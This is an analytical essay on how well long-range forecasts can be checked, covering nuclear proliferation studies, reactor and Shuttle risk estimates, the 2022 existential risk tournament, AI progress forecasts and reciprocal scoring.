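In forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, the nuclear specialists beat both rules by a wide margin and also beat the non-specialists. At five years, they did no better than the rules. On questions about borders, everyone beat the rules, but specialists did no better than non-specialists.

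Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave higher probabilities than non-specialists to the events that happened (an average of 72% against 52%) and lower probabilities to those that did not (9% against 13%). Across all three horizons, when specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the same team's reply to commentators, measured how well people ranked the candidates, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The nuclear specialists scored 0.98 on five-year forecasts and 0.97 on 25-year forecasts, while non-specialists' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

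The forecasts for individual countries suggest why expertise helped with nuclear proliferation but not with border changes. Non-specialists gave higher 25-year probabilities than specialists to Japan (10% against 5%), Taiwan (7% against 1%) and Saudi Arabia (14% against 6%), which had the money or technology to build nuclear weapons and reasons to feel threatened. They gave lower probabilities than specialists to India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that went on to test weapons. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, argues that non-experts overestimate how easy it is to build a nuclear weapon, whereas judging a border dispute takes less technical knowledge. Border changes also have many local causes, and hardly anyone is an expert on all the countries involved, such as Sri Lanka, Nigeria and Canada.

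These results rest on very few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for every case of proliferation, and Pakistan and North Korea count twice because people made forecasts about them in both 1988 and 1997. The main statistical test treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate observations, although a country that tests a weapon within ten years has also done so within 25. The reported significance level, below 0.001, therefore overstates the evidence.

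Tetlock and colleagues checked how much the specialists' advantage over non-specialists depended on how history happened to turn out. Specialists had given Iran a 52% chance of building a nuclear bomb within 25 years, and it came close. Counting Iran as a nuclear power raises the specialists' advantage slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then become nuclear powers too, the advantage would have been 0.36. They think it would have disappeared if even more countries had followed.

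The researchers had also picked slow-moving subjects, where between 5% and 25% of the cases that could change did so over 25 years, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They concede that this was "loading the methodological dice" and that the period was a calm one. The study shows that some political forecasts 25 years ahead contain real information, but not that forecasts of much rarer events do. Its answer scale was too coarse to record such low probabilities well. Someone who thought a country had a 3% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons had to answer either 0 or 10%, and 65% of all the answers were zero.

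The study also tested whether people add up risk correctly over time. Someone who expects a constant 10% risk in each five-year period should give 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, for 25 years. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more gave forecasts for later dates that were lower than this formula implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

### Does accuracy fall with distance?

Public forecasting sites have far more data, though over shorter periods. Charles Dillon, writing for Rethink Priorities, analysed 47,548 predictions by 1,846 users of PredictionBook, a site where anyone can post a question or judge the answer. He grouped the predictions by horizon and calculated the Brier score each group would have had if its forecasts had been perfectly calibrated.

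| Horizon | Predictions | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Long-range forecasts score better than short-range ones in these figures, more likely because they cover different questions than because people forecast better further ahead. Suppose 40% of short-range questions resolve as yes but only 15% of long-range ones do. Someone who knew only these base rates would score 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 on the short-range questions and a better 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.13 on the long-range ones. People also gave more extreme probabilities at longer horizons (last column of the table), which fits this explanation. For any single question, accuracy may still improve as the date approaches.

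On Metaculus, where Dillon had data on 798 resolved questions, the score rose instead, from 0.151 for horizons under a year to between 0.167 and 0.169 for longer ones. The mix of questions could have produced that difference too.

In the nuclear and border study, people answered the same questions at every horizon, but more events happen in 25 years than in five, which makes scores worse even if skill stays the same. Comparing forecasters with the base-rate rule removes much of this effect. The nuclear specialists' score (lower is better) was a third of the rule's at ten years and half at 25 years. On borders, the forecasters' score rose from 64% of the rule's to 88%. These ratios are rough because the published scores are rounded, but they suggest that skill declines at longer horizons and had not disappeared by 25 years.

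Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the scores and extended them to longer periods. The curves imply that soon after the 50-year mark, border forecasts would be no better than always saying 50%, while nuclear specialists' forecasts would still be comfortably better at 100 years. Always saying 50% is a very low standard, however. It scores 0.25, whereas the no-change rule scored a better 0.12 for proliferation over 25 years.

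Dillon also found that events on both sites happened less often than people had predicted, and that the gap seemed to widen at longer horizons. He fitted a rough correction for PredictionBook forecasts of more than five years, which multiplies the forecast by 0.86 and then subtracts 11 percentage points, so a forecast of 50% becomes 32%.

Applying such a correction to forecasts of catastrophe would favour the skeptics, but the formula can't be right for small probabilities, because it turns a 10% forecast into −2%. It is based on everyday questions, often about whether something a user had thought of would happen, and Dillon does not recommend using it to adjust long-range forecasts.

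Scores varied more with experience than with forecast horizon. Users with a single prediction averaged 0.245, barely better than always saying 50%, while those with more than 100 predictions averaged 0.153. When users with fewer than five predictions gave an event an 80% to 90% chance, it happened only 50% to 60% of the time. The gap between new and experienced users may partly reflect who stays on the site, since the most active users showed no clear improvement between their first and last 50 predictions. Still, the poor scores of new users are a reason for caution about catastrophe forecasts from people whose forecasts have never been scored.

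### Economic forecasts over 10, 25 and 50 years

Some economic statistics go back 150 years, which allows a larger test. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six simple statistical models, and no human forecasters, on 136 series covering ten kinds of data, such as GDP growth, inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries. For GDP growth, they gave each model the data for 1871 to 1918 and had it forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. Then they moved forward one year and repeated this until the data ran out. Each forecast was a range that should contain the actual average 68% of the time.

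Some series, such as GDP growth, fluctuate around a fairly stable average. One of the better models for these assumes that each year's value moves part of the way back towards the average. In the median series, its forecast ranges contained the outcome 70% of the time at 10 years, 66% at 25 years and 54% at 50 years. Some other series, such as interest rates, wander without returning to a fixed level. The best model for these was a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds a random step each year. Its median figures at the same horizons were 70%, 72% and 78%, but its results varied much more between series. At 25 years, the middle half ran from 39% to 84%. Lunsford and West consider the better models reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but none of the six well calibrated at 50.

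Good calibration depended on matching the model to the series. When Lunsford and West applied the random walk to the stable series, its ten-year ranges were so wide that they contained the outcome 95% of the time. When they applied the other model to the wandering series, its 25-year ranges contained the outcome only 40% of the time. They could sort the series into the two kinds using more than a century of data, but a forecaster in 1918 would have had to guess which kind each series was. Someone forecasting the effects of a new technology is in a similar position.

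Even 150 years is a short record for testing forecasts this far ahead. Setting aside the first 48 years leaves each series with at most ten separate ten-year periods, four 25-year periods or two 50-year periods. Lunsford and West therefore tested 68% ranges instead of the more usual 90% or 95%. Too few outcomes would have fallen outside a 95% range to count.

### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

Engineers can test their calculations of accident risk sooner, because many copies of a machine can run at once or one machine can be used repeatedly. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team traced the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could melt a reactor's core at two American plants. They estimated the probability of each step and combined these estimates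 to calculate that the chance of a core melting was about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

By the mid-2020s, the world's power reactors had run for a combined 20,000 years or so. At Rasmussen's rate, about one core should have melted. Five did, at least partly: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The chance of five or more would be only 0.4% if the meltdowns were independent, but a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. If we count accidents instead of reactors, the chance of three or more when one is expected is about 8%. The record therefore suggests that Rasmussen's estimate was too low, but doesn't rule out that it was right.

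The comparison is also rough because it depends on which accidents are counted. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that the study did not cover. But a broader definition of core damage would add several smaller accidents that melted some fuel, including one at the Fermi 1 plant in Michigan in 1966.

In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis said it could not tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The accident at Three Mile Island the next year showed one source of that uncertainty. A valve stuck open, causing a leak of a size the study had considered, but the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. The study had dealt mainly with people failing to act when they should, and much less with people taking the wrong action because they misunderstood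 the situation.

At Fukushima, the tsunami knocked out the backup power for several reactors at once. Rasmussen's team had calculated the risk for one reactor at a time. Adding up single-reactor risks for a whole site gives the right average number of melted cores, but it does not show that all the cores may melt in the same accident.

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, on the program's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. Feynman pointed out that at one in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

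The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia.

| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | about 1 in 1.1 million |

The record favours the engineers' estimate over the managers' by about 260,000 to 1. The loss of Challenger alone would have favoured it by nearly 800 to 1. Reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe would favour the skeptics by only 1.25 to 1.

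The failure rate of earlier rockets should already have worried the managers. Feynman cites a study of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 failed, or about one in 25. He thought careful selection of parts and inspection might bring the rate below one in 100, but one in 1,000 was probably out of reach with the technology of the time.

The managers had also misread earlier flights. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets several times before one of them failed on Challenger. On one flight, the gas had burned a third of the way through a seal, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to burn at all, so the damage was a sign that something was wrong. Similarly, foam insulation had broken off and hit Shuttles on many flights that landed safely before a piece punctured Columbia's wing.

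### Nuclear war

Nobody can check an estimated probability of nuclear war against a record of nuclear wars, so people look at near misses, such as false alarms and crises that might have ended in an attack. A list of near misses isn't enough to give a probability, because it doesn't show how likely each one was to lead to war. For example, ten near misses in 80 years would mean an average risk of about 1.25% a year if each had a one-in-ten chance of leading to war, but 0.0125% a year if each had a one-in-1,000 chance.

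Even people closely involved in the same crisis have disagreed widely about its risk. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later suggested a figure of up to one in 100. The crisis ended peacefully, an outcome at least as likely as war under either estimate.

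People's views of near misses may also reflect what they already believe about nuclear deterrence. In 1997 Tetlock asked his 34 forecasters how often the United States and the Soviet Union had come very close to nuclear war. Those who thought deterrence was fragile counted more close calls (a correlation of 0.79) and gave higher probabilities of future nuclear use (correlations of 0.55 for the next ten years and 0.77 for the next hundred). When someone cites near misses to support a high estimate, both may therefore rest on the same belief about deterrence.

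The table below shows the average probabilities these forecasters gave for the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. The last two columns convert each probability into the constant yearly risk that would produce it.

| Period from 1997 | Specialists | Non-specialists | Specialists, per year | Non-specialists, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
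| 50 years | 29% | 30% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The specialists' average figures are fairly consistent with one another, whereas the non-specialists' imply a risk that is highest at the start. Individual answers varied widely, however. On the 100-year question, the standard deviation among specialists was 32 percentage points.

No country used a nuclear weapon in the 25 years to 2022, so the specialists had the better Brier scores. But that outcome was only 1.09 times as likely under their 11% forecast as under the non-specialists' 18%. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if there had been a nuclear war in the first ten years, the non-specialists would have scored better, at 0.73 against 0.85. They add that nobody will ever know whether the yearly risk in that period was 5% or a billion times smaller.

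*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) later asked 110 domain experts and 41 superforecasters about a much worse event, in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median probability was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. This time the specialists were the more worried group, although they were now being compared with superforecasters. If no such catastrophe happens by 2045, the result will favour the superforecasters' median by a factor of 1.04, because it implies a 99% chance of that outcome and the experts' median implies 95%.

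### What made some forecasts checkable

In the cases where people learned from the outcomes, someone had recorded a numerical estimate and defined the event clearly enough for others to agree on whether it had happened. There was usually a simple rule to compare the estimate with, such as a base rate or the continuation of a trend. Most importantly, the event had many chances to happen. Hundreds of reactors ran at the same time, so the world accumulated 20,000 reactor-years in about seven decades, and 21 nuclear candidates went through the same 25 years.

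The managers' estimate of one in 100,000 was also too small for any realistic number of safe flights to confirm, though two accidents were enough to discredit it. Even if all 135 Shuttle flights had returned safely, the engineers' estimate of one in 100 would still have been believable, because it implied a 26% chance of no accidents.

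## The 2022 tournament on existential risk and its first resolved questions

Tetlock had to wait 25 years to score the forecasts he had collected about nuclear proliferation, and only 13 people had made the earliest of them. In 2022 he and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger collection, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which they asked the same people about events two years away and about human extinction by 2100. The organisers wanted to know whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views of the distant future, and whether people who disagree about extinction can change each other's minds.

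### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Bridget Williams, in a summary of the results on biological risk, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organisers recruited the superforecasters with help from Good Judgment, a forecasting company. They found the experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. Few of the experts specialised in any one danger. About 30 specialised in AI and 14 in biological risk, and eight of those 14 were graduate students.

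This way of recruiting probably attracted people who already worried about extinction. One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, quotes the full report's finding that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and guesses that the experts who took part were unusually open to strange ideas.

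Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and revised their forecasts. They gave their final answers in a fourth stage.

Each team also wrote a shared page with the best argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower figures, and the main points of disagreement. On natural epidemics, for example, the teams usually started from the historical record. Most put the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35%, and several calculated that this implied a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The teams then argued about whether vaccines and better public health had lowered the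 risk by more than travel and ageing populations had raised it.

The organisers kept questions about the deadliest pandemics out of these debates because they feared a written argument might give somebody a dangerous idea. Participants answered those questions in private surveys before and after the tournament.

Paying for accuracy works only if the answers are known while the organisers can still pay, so for dates after 2030 they instead rewarded participants for predicting the others' answers. They also gave prizes for good written arguments, to encourage participants to persuade as well as to be right. The institute counts 172 questions in all, while *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts 59, presumably because many of the 172 cover the same event with different deadlines.

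### What the two groups believed

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and extinction as a fall in world population to below 5,000. An unrecoverable collapse that left a million people alive would therefore count only as a catastrophe.

These are the median probabilities for 2100. The experts in each row are specialists in that risk.

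| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Pathogens, engineered or natural | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 6% |

The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% and of a catastrophe from any cause at 20%.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. Their figures imply that an AI catastrophe would have roughly an 18% chance of ending in extinction, compared with 2% for a nuclear one.

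The two groups' estimates differed most in percentage points on AI. The largest ratio in the table is for pathogens, where the experts' figure is 84 times the superforecasters'. But only seven biological-risk specialists completed the closing survey, so one or two different answers could have changed their median a lot.

The superforecasters' medians for separate causes of extinction add up to about 0.47%, including 0.0043% for natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Medians don't have to add up, because the median forecaster can be a different person on each question. Some superforecasters may also have allowed for dangers that the questions didn't cover.

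The gap over AI was much wider for earlier dates. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians for extinction caused by AI:

| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Participants also predicted the year in which humanity will die out. The median was the year 15,000 for superforecasters and 6261 for experts, according to Williams's summary of the tournament's more general questions. If the experts' 6% risk by 2100 continued at the same yearly rate, humanity would have an even chance of dying out by about 2900. The experts' much later median suggests that many of them expect the coming decades to be unusually dangerous and the risk to fall afterwards.

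### Four months of debate

Very few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this is puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially. They think it more likely that people looked for support for what they already believed, especially on questions whose answers would never embarrass them. They point out that people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future.

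That pattern is weak evidence of bias, though, because it has a simpler explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it surpasses people, and who expects that to take decades, would also give extreme forecasts only for distant dates.

The format may have been partly to blame. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic question, then often waiting more than a week for feedback from his teammates, who were about a dozen mostly anonymous users. By then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another participant kept wishing for a call where people could question one another's assumptions. But the institute's 2023 study of AI risk allowed longer and more focused argument between the two sides, and their estimates still ended more than a hundredfold apart.

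### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about level with the bottom 3% of participants.

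Individual participants, however, did not beat the no-change rule or a rule that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The specialists in Tetlock's study of nuclear proliferation also failed to beat the no-change rule over five years, but they beat it easily over 10 and 25. When little has had time to change, a knowledgeable forecaster has few chances to beat a prediction of no change.

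The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts, which would put it ahead of roughly 84% of participants. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the extended trend.

The largest surprises came from AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

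| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong on all four questions. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of two to four. Either way, the evidence concerns the speed of AI progress, and someone who forecasts that correctly could still be wrong about whether AI will kill people.

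Participants also misjudged the computing power behind AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the amount of computing a dollar could buy soon fell outside the superforecasters' 90% range, and that their forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 had proved wrong before that year began.

Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, though the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their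 forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. This may partly explain why the two groups' overall scores were so close.

### Does short-range skill carry over to long-range risk?

The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute had hoped that accurate short-range forecasters would share a view of the long-range risks, which would have given a reason to trust that view.

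Skill at short-range forecasting may not help with questions about extinction. If it did help, and if the evidence available in 2022 pointed towards one answer, the best forecasters should have been closer than the rest to that answer, and so to each other. People with excellent records outside the tournament also disagree. Readers of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* discuss Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record. Thirteen of its members put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, provided no earlier catastrophe prevents it. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at 2.13%. These are different events, but the gap is wide enough to suggest a real disagreement.

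A near-zero correlation could also mean that the test was too weak to detect a real one, because scores reflect luck as well as skill. If a share R of the variation in scores comes from skill, a true correlation of r between skill and beliefs about risk will show up as a correlation of about r√R. For example, if r is 0.3 and skill accounts for a quarter of the variation, the observed correlation should be about 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. With 169 people, that is roughly the smallest correlation that counts as statistically significant, so a real relationship of this size would go undetected about half the time, and more often if some participants skipped questions or dropped out.

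Four times as many questions of the same kind would make the scores more reliable, raising skill's share from 25% to 57% and the expected correlation to 0.23. The study would then have about an 85% chance of detecting the relationship. The 25% is only a guess, but 38 questions is a small number. Even telling an 80% forecast from a 60% one takes about 64 independent questions, and many of the 38 had answers that were easy to guess.

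The scores also could do little to distinguish the forecasters, because their short-range forecasts were often similar. According to a passage from the full report, quoted by a commenter under the institute's announcement, the people most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-range indicators. Two people who give the same forecasts for 2024 will get the same scores, however much their forecasts for 2100 differ. The same problem arises with biological risk. Williams reports that experts gave much higher probabilities than superforecasters to deadly engineered pandemics, but the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for laboratory leaks and bioweapon attacks. She suggests that some people may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific ways a pandemic could start, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing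 a pathogen.

Even a clear correlation between high scores and low risk estimates would have been hard to interpret. Someone who tends to expect little to happen scores well on questions where little happens, and will probably also give a low probability of extinction. That tendency alone could produce the correlation, and it would not make forecasts accurate in a century when something major did happen.

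A small set of questions on which the two sides mostly agreed would be expected to produce roughly this result, so it is weak evidence that skill fails to carry over. Still, the scores don't support the argument that the lower estimates are more credible because the less worried participants were more accurate. The superforecasters' earlier records remain a reason to take them seriously, but in this tournament they were no more accurate overall than the experts, and less accurate about AI.

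### The later panel of AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger group about AI, and does so more often. Its report *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel as a three-year project. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and a separate sample of the public answers the same questions.

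In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score any AI system would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

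The score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. With so few problems, luck could have affected the score: a system that solves a fifth of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time. Still, the question was about the best score, so a forecast for 2030 had come true about five years early.

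The panel soon missed again. In April and May 2026 it forecast the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that the best AI system completes 80% of the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes this measure, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so almost all the growth the panel expected by December had already happened.

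Other forecasts of AI progress have been better. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviews a survey of forecasts for 2025. Respondents were about right on measures of AI research tasks and very hard mathematics, and fairly close on computer use and software repair. Their median forecast for a test of cybersecurity skills was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because respondents did not extend the existing trend. The tournament's participants would also have scored at least as well overall if they had extended existing trends.

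Panel members have raised their forecasts of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, compares their ratings on a ten-point scale with those from nine months earlier. Experts who answered both times moved from 7.86 to 8.06 on average, and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if so, a 50% chance that this will happen by 2047. This implies about a 40% chance of such agreement by 2047.

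In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. Some of the change comes from the definition, because the tournament required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation, while the panel's definition leaves out physical work. On a differently worded question that year, the same superforecasters gave even odds of "advanced AI" by 2060. But the later superforecasters also expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. They predict that AI will manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years before the experts' median date.

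Both groups' recent forecasting errors weaken any low estimate of AI risk that depends on powerful AI being far off, but they don't show whether AI is dangerous.

### What the questions resolving in 2030 can add

The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, and some will provide much more evidence than others. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

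Superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and experts gave 0.35%. If none occurs, that will favour the superforecasters' forecast by a factor of only 1.003. Both groups predicted about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. Because their forecasts were so similar, the outcome may show whether they understand epidemics but not which group understands them better.

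The 2030 results will be more useful for studying forecasting skill over time, because the institute will be able to check whether people who did well on two-year questions also do well on eight-year ones, and whether those who do well on both hold different views about extinction. The results will still cover only a small number of separate developments, since several of the AI and economic questions depend on the same technology.

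Most of the dispute between superforecasters and AI experts would remain even if both groups accepted the experts' view that powerful AI is coming soon. A survey after the tournament asked participants for the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Under that condition, the median superforecaster's estimate rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI expert's rose from 2% to 6%. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold.

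The tournament's forecasts were also all made by October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. A superforecaster who scores badly on AI in 2030 may have changed her mind in 2023. Her score will measure her judgement before ChatGPT, but people deciding how far to trust her in 2030 will want to know her estimate at that time.

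## Eliciting and scoring forecasts when no outcome is available

Most people who made forecasts for 2100 in the 2022 tournament will not live until then, so researchers have looked for ways to judge such forecasts without knowing the outcome. Eliciting the forecasts is also difficult, because the number people give depends on how they are asked.

### Percentages and odds

Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked them for percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

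| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Neither set of answers deserves much trust. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% or 2% on a percentage scale because those are the smallest whole numbers above zero. But 1 in 15 million is about 650 times lower than the 0.0043% that the tournament's superforecasters gave for extinction from natural disasters alone. Few of the graduates can have had reasons to think the risk from asteroids and volcanoes was that much lower. More likely, they used the examples to judge what number to give a very unlikely event.

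The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so we can't tell which change mattered more. Researchers could test this by showing one group the same rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and asking another group for odds after showing them only common events, such as rolling a five.

An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a smaller effect would still matter. If a change of format lowered the AI experts' median only tenfold, their 3% chance of extinction from AI would become 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' 0.38%. Earlier estimates may also have influenced the experts. The tournament's briefing notes on AI listed seven, four of which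 were exactly 5%.

A median of 5% in a survey that uses percentages therefore doesn't show that respondents would reject a figure a thousand times lower. Comparisons between risks within one format may be more reliable. The graduates rated extinction from any cause 2.5 times as likely as extinction from AI when they answered in percentages, and twice as likely in odds.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts when there is no outcome to use. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and splits them into two groups that cannot talk to each other. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, and closer predictions earn bigger prizes. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, her best guess at their median is her own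 best estimate of the answer.

The scheme can also reward low effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. If each expects the others to say zero, none of them gains by doing the work. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, they can win only by doing it too. Organisers can encourage effort by requiring people to contribute to team discussions and offering prizes for written reasoning.

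A forecaster may also know something the other group does not, and would then score better by leaving it out of the forecast. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.

Errors that everyone shares are harder to deal with. Leaving out the cost of effort, the model in *Reciprocal Scoring* has a forecaster choose her forecast f to minimise

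α(f − θ)² + π(f − m)²,

where θ is the true answer and m is the average of the others' forecasts. The weight α stands for how much she cares about being right, and π for the size of the prize. If everybody's evidence is correct on average, her best estimates of θ and m are the same number, and she reports it. Now suppose she has noticed a mistake that makes everyone else's figure too high by b. Setting the derivative to zero shows that she should report a figure that is πb/(α + π) above her own estimate. If the prize matters to her three times as much as the truth, she will repeat three-quarters of a mistake she knows about, and a larger prize would make her repeat more of it. If nobody notices the mistake, everyone repeats all of it and collects good scores.

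Karger and colleagues reply that a forecaster has little reason to expect bias from people with strong track records. This is a good answer for questions like those the people have already forecast well, but nobody has a track record on extinction.

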